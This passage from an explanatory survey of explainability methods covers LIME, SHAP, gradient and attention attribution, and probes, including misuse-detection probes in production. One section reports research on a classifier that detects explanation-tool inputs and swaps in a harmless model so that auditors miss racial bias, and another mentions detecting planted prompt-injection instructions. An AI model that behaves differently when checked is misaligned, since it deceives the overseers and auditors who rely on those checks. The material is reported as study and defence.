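Most of the altered texts are unlike anything a person would write. In an example from Butler and colleagues, masking reduces the opening of a film review, "The sequel truly elevated the original", to "The sequel", two mask markers and "the original". A classifier trained on complete letters has not been trained to give sensible outputs for such fragments. BERT's first round of training did include masked words, but they made up only a small share of each text. So part of a word's score may reflect how the model handles damaged text.

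The Shapley values in the "not good" example depend on the 0.5 that the classifier returned for a text with no words. That number has no clear meaning, since the training data probably contained no such text. If the classifier had returned 0.7 for the empty text, with the other three probabilities unchanged, the score for "good" would have changed sign, from +0.05 to −0.05, and the score for "not" would have been −0.55.

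Lundberg and Lee's definition avoids the problem in principle by averaging over the words that could plausibly replace the missing one, given the words that remain. That average is difficult to compute, so software usually assumes that features are independent, which words in a sentence are not, or fills the gap with a fixed value. The user has to choose whether to delete a word, mask it, or have another model fill the gap, and the choice can change the scores.

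LIME's scores also depend on chance, since two runs on the same letter draw different samples and may rank the words differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces several sources of uncertainty in the scores and argues that users should not overlook them. Drawing more samples reduces the variation between runs but doesn't change how the choice of mask affects the scores.

### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

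A dishonest supplier can exploit the fact that altered inputs look different from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a classifier from a biased model, a harmless model, and a detector that guesses whether an input is a real record or one altered by an explanation method. The classifier sends real records to the biased model and altered ones to the harmless model. People still receive biased decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure the harmless model.

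One of the tests used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida with scores for their risk of reoffending. The biased model used only race. For one defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the attack. After the attack, it gave race 0.0 and an invented, irrelevant feature 0.42. Across all the test cases, the attack displaced race as the most important feature in 100% of LIME's explanations and 84% of SHAP's.

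The attack was somewhat less effective against SHAP. When the harmless model relied on two irrelevant features instead of one, the attack succeeded in only 67% of the COMPAS cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to local accuracy, which tends to spread the scores over several features. The version built to fool LIME made the biased decision for all real COMPAS records, but the version built to fool SHAP did so for only 91%, because its detector sometimes misclassified real records as altered.

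All three datasets in these experiments were tables of facts about people or communities, so the percentages do not carry over to text. The attack might well be easier with text, since a letter full of mask markers is simple to recognise. The attack requires someone who wants to deceive, so a data scientist who runs SHAP on a model she trained herself has little to fear. But if an insurer buys a model and uses SHAP to check it for discrimination, a clean result is not proof. Researchers have continued to look for defences. *SHLIME* (2025), for example, returns to the COMPAS experiment.

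### Generated text has no single label

LIME and SHAP have no single probability to track in a chat model's reply, and removing a word from the prompt may change the reply's wording without changing the decision. The SHAP package handles this by treating each token of the reply as a separate classification. A 2,000-token prompt and a 200-token reply would then produce 400,000 scores, too many for a person to read.

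Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead reduce the whole reply to one number. If the provider returns token probabilities, this number can be the average log-probability of the original reply's tokens given the altered prompt. If the provider returns only text, the model writes a new reply to each altered prompt, and the number measures how similar the new reply is to the original.

Text similarity can be a poor measure of what the user wants to know. "We must reject your claim" and "We must accept your claim" share four of their five words, so their similarity is 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that counts every word equally. A politely reworded rejection might score much lower against the first sentence, even though the outcome for the policyholder is the same. Measures based on meaning should do better, but they are also based on the whole text rather than the decision in it.

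Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities where they are available, because explanations based on them held up best under different tests. But the 88 people they surveyed at a large technology company, all self-described machine-learning practitioners who use language models, judged explanations based on a text-similarity measure to be more faithful. They saw only highlighted text and the model's summary, so their answers are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

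### Scoring sentences and passages

Most research on generated text reduces the number of model calls by scoring units larger than words. MExGen, a method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, starts with sentences and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. Its version of LIME uses a fixed number of calls per unit. At ten calls per unit, for example, a prompt of 80 sentences would take about 800 calls before any splitting.

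The MExGen paper tested its method by removing the highest-ranked parts of each input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. MExGen's version of LIME beat the SHAP package's default method for text on all five combinations of dataset and model. The difference was clear for a small summarisation model (14.7 against 10.7 on news articles) and slight for a question-answering model (61.2 against 59.4). The models tested are now old, and the largest had 20 billion parameters.

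Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, applied the Shapley idea to chat models that return only text. TokenSHAP prompts the model with different subsets of the prompt's tokens and compares each reply with the reply to the full prompt. It measures similarity by the words the replies share, with less weight on common words. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is included minus the average when it is left out. This calculation gives all subsets equal weight, so in general it only approximates the Shapley value.

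Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts, which a good method should score lower than the real words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked a language model to rate the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so it is hard to know how much of TokenSHAP's 0.033 is noise.

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, a tool for software developers built on TokenSHAP. It divides a programming request into meaningful parts, such as the task description and the rules for special cases, and code into statements. A prompt of 200 tokens might become eight parts, which have only 256 subsets. FeatureSHAP then compares the outputs using a measure designed for either code or meaning, depending on the task.

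Its main test also used irrelevant insertions, such as a sentence about zebras in a request for a sorting function. Across four models and two tasks, FeatureSHAP gave the inserted sentence an average of 0.010 to 0.049 of the total score, compared with 0.161 to 0.194 for random scoring. But the test was very easy to pass. Vitale and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model's output was identical with and without the inserted sentence. They also report a setting that makes the software, in TokenSHAP's procedure, remove just one part at a time. With that setting, removing the sentence changes nothing in any of the cases they kept, so a score near zero is almost automatic. The test does not show whether FeatureSHAP ranks the parts that matter in the right order.

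In a harder version, the inserted sentence came from another programming task. In five of eight comparisons, FeatureSHAP gave this sentence a lower average score than a language model asked to rate the parts did, and in the other three it gave a higher one. The language model could spot an out-of-place sentence just by reading it, without information about how the model being explained had behaved.

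*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores sentences or passages in documents supplied to the model, and needs far fewer calls. It removes random sets of sentences, records how probable the original reply remains, and fits a sparse linear model, much as LIME does. In one example, it scored 98 sentences using 32 altered contexts, about a third of the calls needed to remove each sentence in turn. So few calls are enough because a statement in the reply usually depends on only a handful of sentences.

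The ContextCite paper compares its method with removing one sentence at a time and with methods based on attention, gradients and similarity. The tests used two question-answering datasets, one news summary dataset and two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 altered contexts, ContextCite matched or beat all the alternatives at finding the sentences whose removal most reduced the reply's probability. It can also help find instructions that an attacker has planted in a document to change the model's answer, and in tests it ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This result is stronger evidence than the insertion tests for TokenSHAP and FeatureSHAP, because the test checked whether the method finds text that did affect the output.

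However, ContextCite needs the probability of the original reply, so it does not work with a provider that returns only text. Work from 2026 also reduces the number of calls but adds other requirements. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) scores about ten retrieved passages by sampling 50 random orders. This takes up to 500 evaluations, compared with 1,024 for the exact calculation, and requires training a scoring function first. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing each token individually. Measuring these effects directly takes 2,000 calls for a 2,000-token prompt. With the paper's method, the number of calls depends on how much error the user accepts and does not grow with the length of the prompt.

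Liaw and colleagues prove this under an assumption about how smoothly the output changes as tokens fade out, and report accurate estimates on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The method needs gradients, so companies with API-only access cannot use it. It also has the same weakness as removing single words. For "not good", removing one word at a time gives −0.8 and −0.3, which add up to −1.1, although the output changed by only −0.4.

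### Little evidence of use outside research

Companies can obtain several of these tools. IBM Research released MExGen in an open-source toolkit. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) compares that toolkit with six other packages and methods for explaining generated text, and lists only IBM's toolkit and the SHAP package as working through an API. ContextCite's code is also public. But the availability of these tools doesn't show that companies use them, and the studies of them contain little about companies that run them on live systems.

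User ratings of the tools are not a good guide either. Vitale and colleagues describe the 37 participants in their survey of FeatureSHAP as practitioners, but about 70% were doctoral or master's students, and only seven worked in industry. They came from the researchers' own academic network. They typically rated FeatureSHAP 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, although one worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but neglected the rest.

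*Shapley in Context* (2026) proposes using Shapley values to manage the risks of models that read financial text, and lists the amount of computation they require as a limitation. None of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed mentioned TokenSHAP, MExGen or ContextCite, but all three came out during the interviews or just as they ended.

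## Saliency from gradients and attention

Saliency methods score words using gradients or attention weights. They usually need far fewer model runs than LIME and SHAP, but they do not work with API-only access. The two main gradient methods differ in how well their scores account for the output.

### Gradient-times-input

For an output F and an input made up of the numbers x₁ to xₙ, the gradient-times-input score of number i is:

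score(i) = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

The gradient-times-input method comes from linear models, where people often multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature to see what drove a prediction. In a neural network, the closest equivalent of a coefficient is a gradient. A language model's inputs are token embeddings, the lists of numbers it looks up for each token. Software multiplies each number by its gradient and usually adds the products to get one score per token. For a written reply, the quantity being explained can be the log-probability of that reply, as in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026).

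The scores do not always add up to the output. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ has an output of 2 at the point (1, 2). The gradient is x₂ = 2 for x₁ and x₁ = 1 for x₂. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives scores of 1 × 2 = 2 and 2 × 1 = 2. They add up to 4, twice the output, because each score equals the whole product x₁ × x₂.

Gradient-times-input can also give too little credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, although x is the only reason that the output is 1. Similarly, if a letter to the insurer's classifier contains three reasons, each sufficient for rejection, a slight change to any one of them could barely affect the probability, and all three may get low scores.

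### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients addresses both problems by averaging gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of information, to the real input x:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In the example above, with a baseline of (0, 0), the point a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input is (α, 2α). The gradients at that point are 2α for x₁ and α for x₂, which average 1 and 0.5 over the line. Multiplying these averages by the change in each variable, 1 and 2, gives scores of 1 and 1, which add up to the output of 2.

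This property, called completeness, means that the scores always sum to the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline. SHAP's local accuracy is the same idea. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Users can add up the scores and use more points if the total is off.

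The same paper proves that Integrated Gradients is the only method based on a single path from baseline to input that always treats interchangeable variables equally. The result doesn't apply to SHAP, which averages over many paths, and the two methods can disagree. For example, if the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while Shapley values give each variable half. The paper acknowledges that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective. Later work found other sets of conditions that lead to Integrated Gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the path and the class of methods in advance.

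### The baseline for text

Changing the baseline can change the scores completely, even when the function and the input stay the same. If the baseline in the example is (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), x₁ has the same value in the baseline and the input, so it gets a score of 0, while x₂ gets 1.

A black picture is a natural baseline for images because it is a valid input that shows nothing, but text has no obvious equivalent. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends setting every embedding to zero, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, but acknowledges that this isn't a valid text input. The points between the baseline and the letter aren't valid either. Halfway along, each token's embedding is half its normal size and corresponds to no word. An engineer could use padding or mask tokens instead, but this would compare the letter with a different representation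 of missing text.

The paper also advises choosing a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores divide up the whole output. That may be impossible for a classifier with two labels. If the insurer's model gives the baseline a 0.5 probability of rejection and the letter 0.91, the scores add up to 0.41. They account for the increase over the baseline but not for the baseline's own 0.5.

Even with an imperfect baseline, the scores can reveal errors that a developer would want to know about. The paper applied Integrated Gradients to a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. High scores for "how many" in questions with numerical answers made sense, but the name "charles" also scored highly as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

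### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are tempting as explanations because the model already computes them. In the text classifiers of the late 2010s, a recurrent network read the words in order and produced a list of numbers for each position. An attention layer then gave each position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the classifier made its prediction from the weighted average of the lists. Researchers often shaded the words by weight and presented the shaded text as the reason for the prediction.

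Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on classification, question answering and detecting logical relations between sentences. They ranked words by attention and used Kendall's τ to compare that ranking with rankings by gradient and by the effect of removing each word. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For classifiers that read text in both directions, average agreement with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.81.

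That difference suggests the problem arises because the numbers at one position in a recurrent network also carry information from the surrounding words. A large weight on the position of "was" may therefore reflect the nearby word "waste". Transformers mix information between positions at every layer, so they should have the same problem.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models with everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the new ones emphasized "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was still 0.01. A reader shown the new weights would explain the same prediction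 quite differently. Changing the weights did change the output in some cases, such as patient records that the model classified as showing diabetes, where a few words were decisive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had set those weights by hand, separately for each text, so the weights did not come from an actual trained model, which computes its attention together with its other parts. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be a valid explanation without being the only one.

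They ran four tests on recurrent classifiers:

- **Equal weights.** They fixed all attention weights to the same value. On one news dataset, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention hardly mattered there and the dataset could not settle the dispute. For diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Repeated training.** They trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies normally. It was stable for short film-review sentences but varied considerably for records without diabetes.
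- **Transfer to a simpler model.** They gave the attention weights to a model that looks at each word without its context, to see whether the weights helped.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete model to match the original's predictions while using attention as different as possible, across the whole dataset.

The adversary succeeded. On long film reviews, it reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with substantially different attention. But its weights were mostly poor guides for the simpler model, as these F1 scores show:

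| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't prove that the original model relied on those words in the way the weights suggest. A word can be useful for predicting diabetes in general and still have little effect on one output.

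Both papers found that very different attention weights can accompany the same predictions, so a map of those weights cannot be the one faithful account of a decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the user wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) reached a similar middle position by altering attention weights in trained classifiers. It found that attention "noisily predicts" importance, but that rankings based on gradients often predicted the effect of a change better. Given that result, there seems to be little reason to choose raw attention when gradients are also available. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites researchers who asked why the field worried about attention at all when saliency measures already existed.

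Neither side tested transformers, which have many sets of attention weights at every layer instead of a single set, so an engineer would have to decide which to display or how to combine them. According to an overview cited in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), how useful attention is as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

### Explanations of a randomised model

Gradient methods have also faced serious doubts. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests based on the idea that an explanation of a trained model should change if the training is undone. One test replaces the model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The other trains a new model on data with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise the examples, and compares its explanations with those of a model trained on the correct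 labels.

All the experiments used images. When the network's weights were randomised, plain gradients changed substantially and so passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model.

Gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients fell in between. Once the top layers were randomised, the signs of their scores were unrelated to the original signs, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the saliency map even after many more layers had been randomised. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's shape shows through whatever the gradients are. A viewer could easily mistake the map for a sensible explanation.

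Language models might have a similar problem, since a token with a large embedding could get a large score under almost any gradients. The image results don't establish this, but an engineer with access to the weights could check by randomising them in a copy of the classifier and comparing the two sets of highlights. The comparison should include the signs of the scores, which a single-colour display would hide.

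*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that test results depend on the data, so a failed test is not always conclusive. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. When an image contains a single object, the saliency maps for a trained and an untrained model may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. Passing is also weak evidence, because an explanation can depend on what the model learned and still be wrong.

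### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on methods that are complete, in the sense above, and linear. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

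Suppose a model estimates the probability of rejection from a single input, the number of days a home stood empty. It gives 0.1 for 0 days, the baseline, and 0.6 for 90 days. Completeness requires the score for the 90-day case to be the difference, 0.5. Now suppose the probability at 80 days is 0.5 in one version of the model and 0.7 in another. The 90-day score is still 0.5 in both, so the policyholder cannot tell from it whether ten fewer days would have helped.

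The theorem extends this to many features. A user might try to tell from a feature's score which of two behaviours a model shows near the input, such as a rising or a falling output. For any rule the user adopts, the worst-case rate of correct detections is no higher than the worst-case rate of false alarms, so in the worst case the rule does no better than random guessing.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as 0 days lies outside the range from 80 to 100. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

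The result concerns the worst case, and attribution scores might be more reliable on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores could show in which direction to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. None of the experiments used text.

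The theorems do not rule out every method. For linear models, most attribution methods recover the behaviour correctly. Plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes. A user can also run the model repeatedly on changed inputs, though this may take a lot of computation. In one example with ten features, detecting sensitivity more than 90% of the time took about 20,000 runs.

Applying the result to text takes some care because the proof assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. Embeddings are continuous, but policyholders rarely ask about a tiny shift in the embedding of "empty". They want to know what would have happened without the word. An engineer can find out by deleting it and rerunning the model, and the theorems are a good reason to do that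 before trusting a score.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable. For example, if "empty" and "unoccupied" nearly always occur together, two equally accurate models may rely on different words. A faithful ranking would then change when the insurer retrains its model, even if the decisions stay the same.

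### Relevance propagation in transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces ordinary gradients with rules for passing credit backwards. It starts with the model's score for an output and divides it among the units in the layer below, then repeats this down to the input tokens. At each layer, the shares are meant to add up to the original score.

Researchers introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015, but applying it to transformers required new rules for operations such as attention. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions applied these rules only within the attention blocks and left out the other main component of each layer. AttnLRP, a 2024 version, is now common in language model research. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shows that a calculation closely based on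 AttnLRP amounts to gradient-times-input with modified gradients. This calculation takes a single backward pass through the model.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to study why language models fail on realistic benchmarks. It explains the difference between the model's scores for a wrong token and an alternative, rather than explaining the wrong token by itself. For the insurer, this would mean asking which words favoured "reject" over "accept", which is closer to the policyholder's question than asking what made "reject" likely. The paper uses AttnLRP for its faithfulness, although the method does not strictly preserve total relevance from layer to layer.

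Another weakness of LRP, according to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is that it can produce different scores for two networks that give identical outputs for every input. This is a clear fault if the aim is to describe how outputs depend on inputs. It matters less if the aim is to understand how a particular network computes its outputs, since the two networks may compute them differently.

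Researchers are still revising the rules of LRP. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions should also have attributed relevance to word positions. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) builds LRP on the record of operations that software already keeps for computing gradients, so that engineers would not need new rules for each model design.

Gradient-based methods also use a lot of memory, because the software has to store intermediate results for the backward pass. *AtMan* (2023) instead manipulates attention inside the transformer to save memory. This may not save time, since changing attention to one token at a time requires a run for each change.

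### Tests on recent generative models

Recent tests have not shown either gradients or attention to be clearly better. *ICE* (2026) compared them on seven models and six languages. Gradients scored higher for faithfulness with LFM2 on French text (73.4% against 59.6%), while attention scored slightly higher with Qwen on German text (82.7% against 80.4%). The results also depended on how the test altered the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that existing tests can favour a method merely because more of the original text remains after the alteration. Older rankings of these methods may therefore be unreliable.

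The evidence is stronger for changing how the scores handle generated text. When a model writes several steps of reasoning before its answer, much of the direct credit for the answer goes to those steps, as with the translation example from Nguyen. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the credit back through those steps to the prompt. On two question-answering datasets, with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 8 billion parameters, this improved five existing attribution methods in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems the average gain was 16%. These models are small by current standards, but the consistency across methods suggests that the gain comes from tracing the steps, regardless of which attribution method supplies the scores.

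### Cheaper than SHAP, but named less often

Gradient-times-input needs one forward run and one backward pass, about as much compute as three ordinary runs. Integrated Gradients with 50 points would take the equivalent of about 150 runs, still far fewer than the thousands LIME needs. SHAP needs n runs for every random order of n words that it samples. The number of gradient passes doesn't have to grow with the length of the text, although each pass takes longer. But for a chat model, explaining each token of a 200-token reply separately would take 200 backward passes, or 200 for each point with Integrated Gradients.

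Slightly fewer of the people interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues named gradient-based methods than SHAP or LIME. The differences were only one or two people and could easily be chance. It matters more that gradient methods had no lead, even though interviewees complained about the computation and memory that explanations require, and about delays that made them impractical in live systems.

Dhaini and colleagues don't report why people chose one method over another, but there are several likely reasons. Speed matters little when the classifier is small and the text is short, because even thousands of runs may take only seconds. SHAP and LIME work on any classifier, so a team can use one tool for all of its classifiers. Integrated Gradients requires a baseline, which the engineer may struggle to justify to a client. SHAP software often sets the equivalent by default, which is convenient even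 if the choice is no easier to defend.

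## Probing: from research tool to production classifier

Gradients and attention weights give a score to each word of the input. A probe uses the model's activations to predict one property chosen in advance, such as whether a word is a noun. Researchers built the first probes to study what neural networks encode, and practitioners said almost nothing about them in the interviews. Yet Google, Anthropic and the Japanese internet company Rakuten now run probes in live products to detect misuse or personal data.

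### How to build a probe

Suppose a company wants to remove names, addresses and phone numbers from customers' messages before it processes them further. An engineer could build a probe for this in four steps:

1. Collect messages and label every token as personal data (1) or not (0).
2. Run a language model on the messages without changing its weights, and save each token's activation at one layer, often near the middle.
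3. Train a logistic regression to predict the labels from the saved activations.
4. Count its errors on messages that played no part in the training.

For a token with activation h, the logistic regression gives the probability

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w contains one weight for each number in the activation, w · h is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is −log p for a token of personal data and −log(1 − p) for any other token, so it is largest for confident mistakes. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average loss.

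For a toy model with only two activation values per token, training might produce w = (2, −1) and b = −1. In the message "Please call Keiko", if the activation of "Keiko" is (1.8, 0.4), then w · h + b = 3.6 − 0.4 − 1 = 2.2, and the probability of personal data is 0.90. If the activation of "call" is (0.2, 0.9), the sum is −1.5 and the probability is 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would remove "Keiko" and keep "call". For a real model with 4,096 activation values per token, the probe would have 4,097 numbers to learn.

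The simplest way to label a whole prompt is to combine its tokens' activations by averaging them. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained a probe on averaged activations at Anthropic, using about 70,000 prompts written by language models. Half were attempts to obtain information about biological weapons, and half were harmless.

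### Control tasks

Early probing papers were mostly about grammar. A typical probe predicted the part of speech of each word from its activation, and high accuracy seemed to show that the model had learned grammar from plain text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that the probe, which is trained on labelled examples, might have learned the task by itself. If an activation reveals which word it belongs to, a flexible probe can memorise that "table" is usually a noun.

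Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how much a probe can memorise. They gave each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "table" might be tagged as an adverb throughout. No language model could have learned these tags from text, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

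They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. In a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of network did slightly better on the random version (93.0) than on the real one (92.3).

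Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because a probe can identify individual words more easily there.

Other researchers agreed that probes need a control but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike real language because the best possible model for them is one that only memorises. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to somebody who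 already has the activations. Fewer bits mean the property is easier to extract, and the measure does not depend on careful tuning of the probe.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity gave a misleading ranking. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that gap made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The random tags are attached to words, and activations encode which word is which, so some of the success on a control task may come from the model's activations.

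Control tasks remain in use despite these objections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still presents selectivity as the basic check on a probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to probes that predict which activations from a chain of thought will help a model when researchers insert them into another run. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control probes therefore train on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

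The engineer can check the personal-data filter more directly by testing the probe on names that never occur in the training messages, since memorising "Keiko" does not help it detect "Haruto".

### Decodable but unused

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the activations contain some information. The model may never use it, as in the experiment with tense and number that Lyu and colleagues cite. Calderon and Reichart add that how people communicate probing results matters a great deal, because a stakeholder can easily take "the model encodes this" to mean "the model decided on this basis".

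Researchers have replied with causal tests, which change the activations and measure what happens to the output. One such test removes whatever the probe relied on:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] × w

For "Keiko" in the example, w · h is 3.2 and w · w is 5, so the altered activation h′ is (1.8, 0.4) − 0.64 × (2, −1) = (0.52, 1.04), and w · h′ is zero. If the engineer does this to every token, the probe returns σ(−1) = 0.27 for all of them and no longer separates names from other words. The engineer then lets the model continue from the altered activations. If it still produces the same reply, beginning "Dear Keiko", the reply probably did not depend on the information the probe was using.

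An unchanged reply is inconclusive because the same information may remain elsewhere in the activation. Researchers may therefore train a new probe on the altered activations and repeat the removal until no probe succeeds. A changed reply is also inconclusive because the removal may have damaged something else, so removing a random direction of similar importance gives a useful comparison.

Such tests are uncommon. Calderon and Reichart found that 5.2% of explainability papers in natural language processing and 1.9% in other fields used any causal method.

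*Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Probes could detect them from the model's activations, but steering, which changes the activations to change the output, did not correct them in any of the seven models tested. The models may still use the information that the probes detected, since steering is a crude tool and may fail for other reasons. Even so, engineers should not assume that a working detector also gives them a way to correct hallucinations.

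In the same paper, the model's output confidence was at least about as good a sign of hallucination as a probe in every model above 410 million parameters. The paper describes probes as useful mainly when a warning is needed before the model writes anything, for example to trigger a document search first. It recommends combining probes with output confidence.

### Common in neuroscience, missing from the interviews

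Neuroscience is the only field in Calderon and Reichart's data where probing dominates, and 64% of its papers use it. In a typical study, researchers record volunteers' brain activity while they read or hear a text, and a language model processes the same text. A regression then predicts the recordings from the model's activations, and the researchers compare layers or models by how accurate the predictions are. Whether the model uses the information it encodes matters less in these studies, and Calderon and Reichart found no causal methods among the neuroscience papers.

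Probes did not come up in the interviews by Dhaini and colleagues because a probe requires somebody to choose a property and collect labelled examples of it, and a claims handler who asks why a model rejected a letter usually has no particular property in mind. SHAP can at least give the handler a list of candidates.

The interviews may also have missed some probes because Dhaini and colleagues asked about explainability, and an engineer who maintains a misuse detector would probably describe the job as security or content moderation. The best-documented probes in production are all misuse detectors.

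### Google's misuse detector for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., January 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes that Google has since put into public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks partly because such requests are hard to classify. A request to find weaknesses in a program may come from a criminal or from the program's owner, and in either case it looks a lot like an ordinary coding question.

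A company can also ask a second language model to judge every prompt, but Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe avoids most of this expense because it reuses activations the main model already computes to answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model with 4,096 activation values per token, a linear probe at one layer takes about 4,000 multiplications per token, while the model takes about 8 billion, or two million times as many. Google's best probes are more elaborate but still cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

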